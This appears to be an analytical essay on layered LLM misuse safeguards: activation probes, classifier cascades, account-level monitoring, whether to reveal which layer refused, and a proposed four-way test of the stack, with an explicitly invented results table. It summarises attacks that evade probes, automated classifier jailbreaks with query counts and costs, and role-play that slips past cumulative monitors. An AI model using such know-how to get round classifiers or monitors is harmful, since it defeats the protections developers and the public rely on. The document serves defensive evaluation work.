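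| Type of attack | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another model had disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe and Flash each did better on some types of input, which is a reason to use both. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of inputs to Flash, the pair had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a low figure is mainly evidence of few false alarms.

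A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. The selected probe instead used the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens.

### When the probe is the way in

None of this makes a probe safe against somebody who is trying to beat it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a middle-layer probe with its threshold set to block about 1% of general instructions, and it stopped none of the prompts written to evade it. The attack lowered the average score by 66 points. The developer couldn't simply have lowered the threshold in response, because it already blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the benchmark.

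Their attacker could check every candidate prompt against the probe and Anthropic's human testers couldn't, so the two results are compatible. Ordinary writing can also disturb a probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes how a typo sharply shifts the activations at the misspelled token, an effect that fades quickly over the following text. A probe that reads a single position is presumably more vulnerable to this than one that combines many.

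The weakness matters most in a cascade, where an attack that gets past the probe never reaches the external classifier. A developer could also send the external classifier a random sample of the exchanges the probe cleared. That wouldn't stop the first such attack, but it might reveal the pattern.

### Looking across an account

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak leaves evidence that is visible only across many exchanges. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) introduces an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the classifier flagged each attempt. According to UK AISI, the attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 to beat Anthropic's classifiers, and 800,000 queries and $210 to beat GPT-5's input classifier. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across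 many requests. Its researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and ordinary accounts would probably have lost access.

Monitoring over time is much less useful when an attack triggers few flags. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm as a conversation goes on. It raised no alarm in 88% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks. The monitor relies on attacks becoming steadily more harmful, but in a role-play each message can look innocent. The published counts imply that it was slightly less likely to raise an alarm in the successful jailbreaks (12%) than in the other conversations (15%).

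Account-level checks can also affect legitimate work on unrelated subjects. OpenAI says it may temporarily run extra checks on everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra if that account has made many risky biology or cybersecurity requests. A security researcher might then wait longer for help with a spreadsheet.

### Should a user know which layer said no?

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, because their staged attack relied on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the main model could write the refusal. They also recommend running every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage blocked it. In their summary for FAR.AI, they add that developers should keep production filters strictly separate from publicly available models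 and test the whole system with attacks designed to get past several layers.

The last recommendation is the easiest to accept, since conventional attacks had made their own pipeline look almost perfect. Hiding the layer is more debatable, because an attacker can still practice on another pipeline. The version of the attack that did so used 15 hours of computing on a high-end chip instead of 507. It also sent the target far fewer queries, which makes it harder for account monitoring to detect.

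A skilled attacker may also be able to tell which layer blocked a request even when refusals are uniform. UK AISI got past the main models' refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. An attacker with such a jailbreak can guess that any remaining block comes from a classifier. To disguise response times in a cascade, the developer would also have to run the slow classifier on all traffic or delay every answer.

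The main objection to making all refusals look alike, as FAR.AI recommends, is the loss to legitimate users. Anthropic does nearly the opposite. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier's refusal comes with its own label, which usually names the policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity. A programmer's software can then retry the request on another model, and the response names the model that answered. Without the label, the software couldn't tell whether a retry was worthwhile, and a user who wanted to contest a mistaken refusal wouldn't know what had caused it. Outside testers also use the information about which model answered. For example, UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes test software that records it for each answer.

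Anthropic instead tries to discourage large-scale searches by charging for blocked biology requests, even when the user receives no text. It does this because it measures few false positives in biology, though biologists with legitimate requests are still occasionally charged for ones blocked by mistake. It does not charge for blocked cybersecurity requests.

FAR.AI's proposal would hide less than the safeguard that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5, because users would still know they had been refused. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* made a similar distinction. It accepted the visible biology and cybersecurity filters as frustrating but consistent, but criticised the safeguard against rival developers. A developer could tell users that a request was blocked and on what subject, and keep the exact layer and score in logs for its own staff and outside testers. Hiding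 more than that seems hard to justify, because secrecy would do little to hinder a skilled attacker.

### Dividing the work

One approach is to use classifiers for a few catastrophic subjects and leave everything else to the model's judgment. This keeps false refusals away from most users and concentrates them in a few professions. If biology makes up 2% of legitimate requests and a classifier wrongly blocks 10% of those, it blocks only 0.2% of all legitimate requests, but one in ten of a biologist's requests about biology. Even with a narrow list, the increase in refusals can be noticeable. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for customers who use the model through Amazon, warns that its refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models.

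The drawback is that other subjects have only one layer. This may be why the jailbreak Davies described for those subjects took much less time than the one for biology.

The alternative is to make each layer strong enough to work alone. Anthropic doesn't claim to have achieved this. It describes Fable 5's safeguards as imperfect individually, but says that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. However, layers of very different strengths can produce the same combined miss rate. If failures are independent, a system whose refusals and classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests will miss 1% overall, and so will a system whose refusals miss 50% and whose classifier misses 2%. Without the classifier, the first system fails on 10% of harmful requests and the second on 50%.

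Anthropic already offers Mythos 5 to vetted customers without the cybersecurity classifiers. A thief who copied the weights would face neither classifiers nor vetting.

Making both layers strong everywhere would block more legitimate requests, because each layer needs a margin for error and a request has to get past both. For subjects where attackers and defenders ask the same questions, a strict model would also be less useful to vetted customers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a compromise in which the model is trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, while classifiers check for subtler signs of misuse. Verified professionals can apply for more access. Two strong layers make the most sense for a short list of catastrophic harms, especially if the developer might offer the model without its classifiers.

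### A test of the whole stack

To find out what each layer adds, a developer needs to test the model with both layers, with each one alone, and with neither. The classifier alone means a classifier around a version of the model without refusal training, the combination missing from Anthropic's first bounty experiment. The test could go as follows:

1. Send one fixed set of harmful prompts to all four systems.
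2. Attack each system afresh with at least two kinds of adaptive attack, and repeat each attack at least three times. With Llama 2, two runs gave Alotaibi and Ahmed a clear result that the third run overturned.
3. Send ordinary and specialist harmless requests to all four systems, using different collections from the one that set the thresholds.
4. Repeat the main tests on the finished product. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks even when the classifier itself was sound.

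Before spending much on the full test, the developer can attack the model without its classifiers and send it some harmless requests. If almost no attacks succeed, or the model refuses almost everything, the full test will reveal little about how much the layers' failures overlap.

The results below are invented.

| System (invented results) | Harmful answers to 1,000 fixed prompts | Adaptive attack success in three runs | Refusals of 1,000 harmless specialist requests |
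|---|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | 800 | 97%, 98%, 99% | 0 |
| Refusal training only | 200 | 86%, 91%, 88% | 20 |
| Classifier only | 80 | 37%, 44%, 40% | 50 |
| Both layers | 50 | 35%, 42%, 39% | 90 |

The classifier misses 10% of the harmful answers from the unrestricted model (80 of 800), but 25% of those from the model with refusal training (50 of 200). If the two layers failed independently, only about 20 harmful answers would get past both. Their failures therefore overlap more than they would by chance, although refusal training still reduces the number of harmful answers that get through from 80 to 50.

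Refusal training adds no measurable protection against the adaptive attack once the classifier is in place, because the difference between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between runs. A developer who tested only the fixed prompts would overestimate how much refusal training helps against a skilled attacker. Offering the model without its classifier is also risky, since the adaptive attack then succeeds almost nine times in ten (second row).

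Another problem is that the stack refuses 90 harmless requests. If the layers worked separately, it would refuse at most 70, the sum of the 20 and 50 they refuse on their own. At least 20 refusals therefore result from the way the layers affect each other, as happened in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack.

The developer should then read the 50 answers that got past both layers and look for something they share, such as a language or a specialised field. After fixing the problem, the developer needs new prompts for the next test, because the old ones can only show whether it fixed the known cases.
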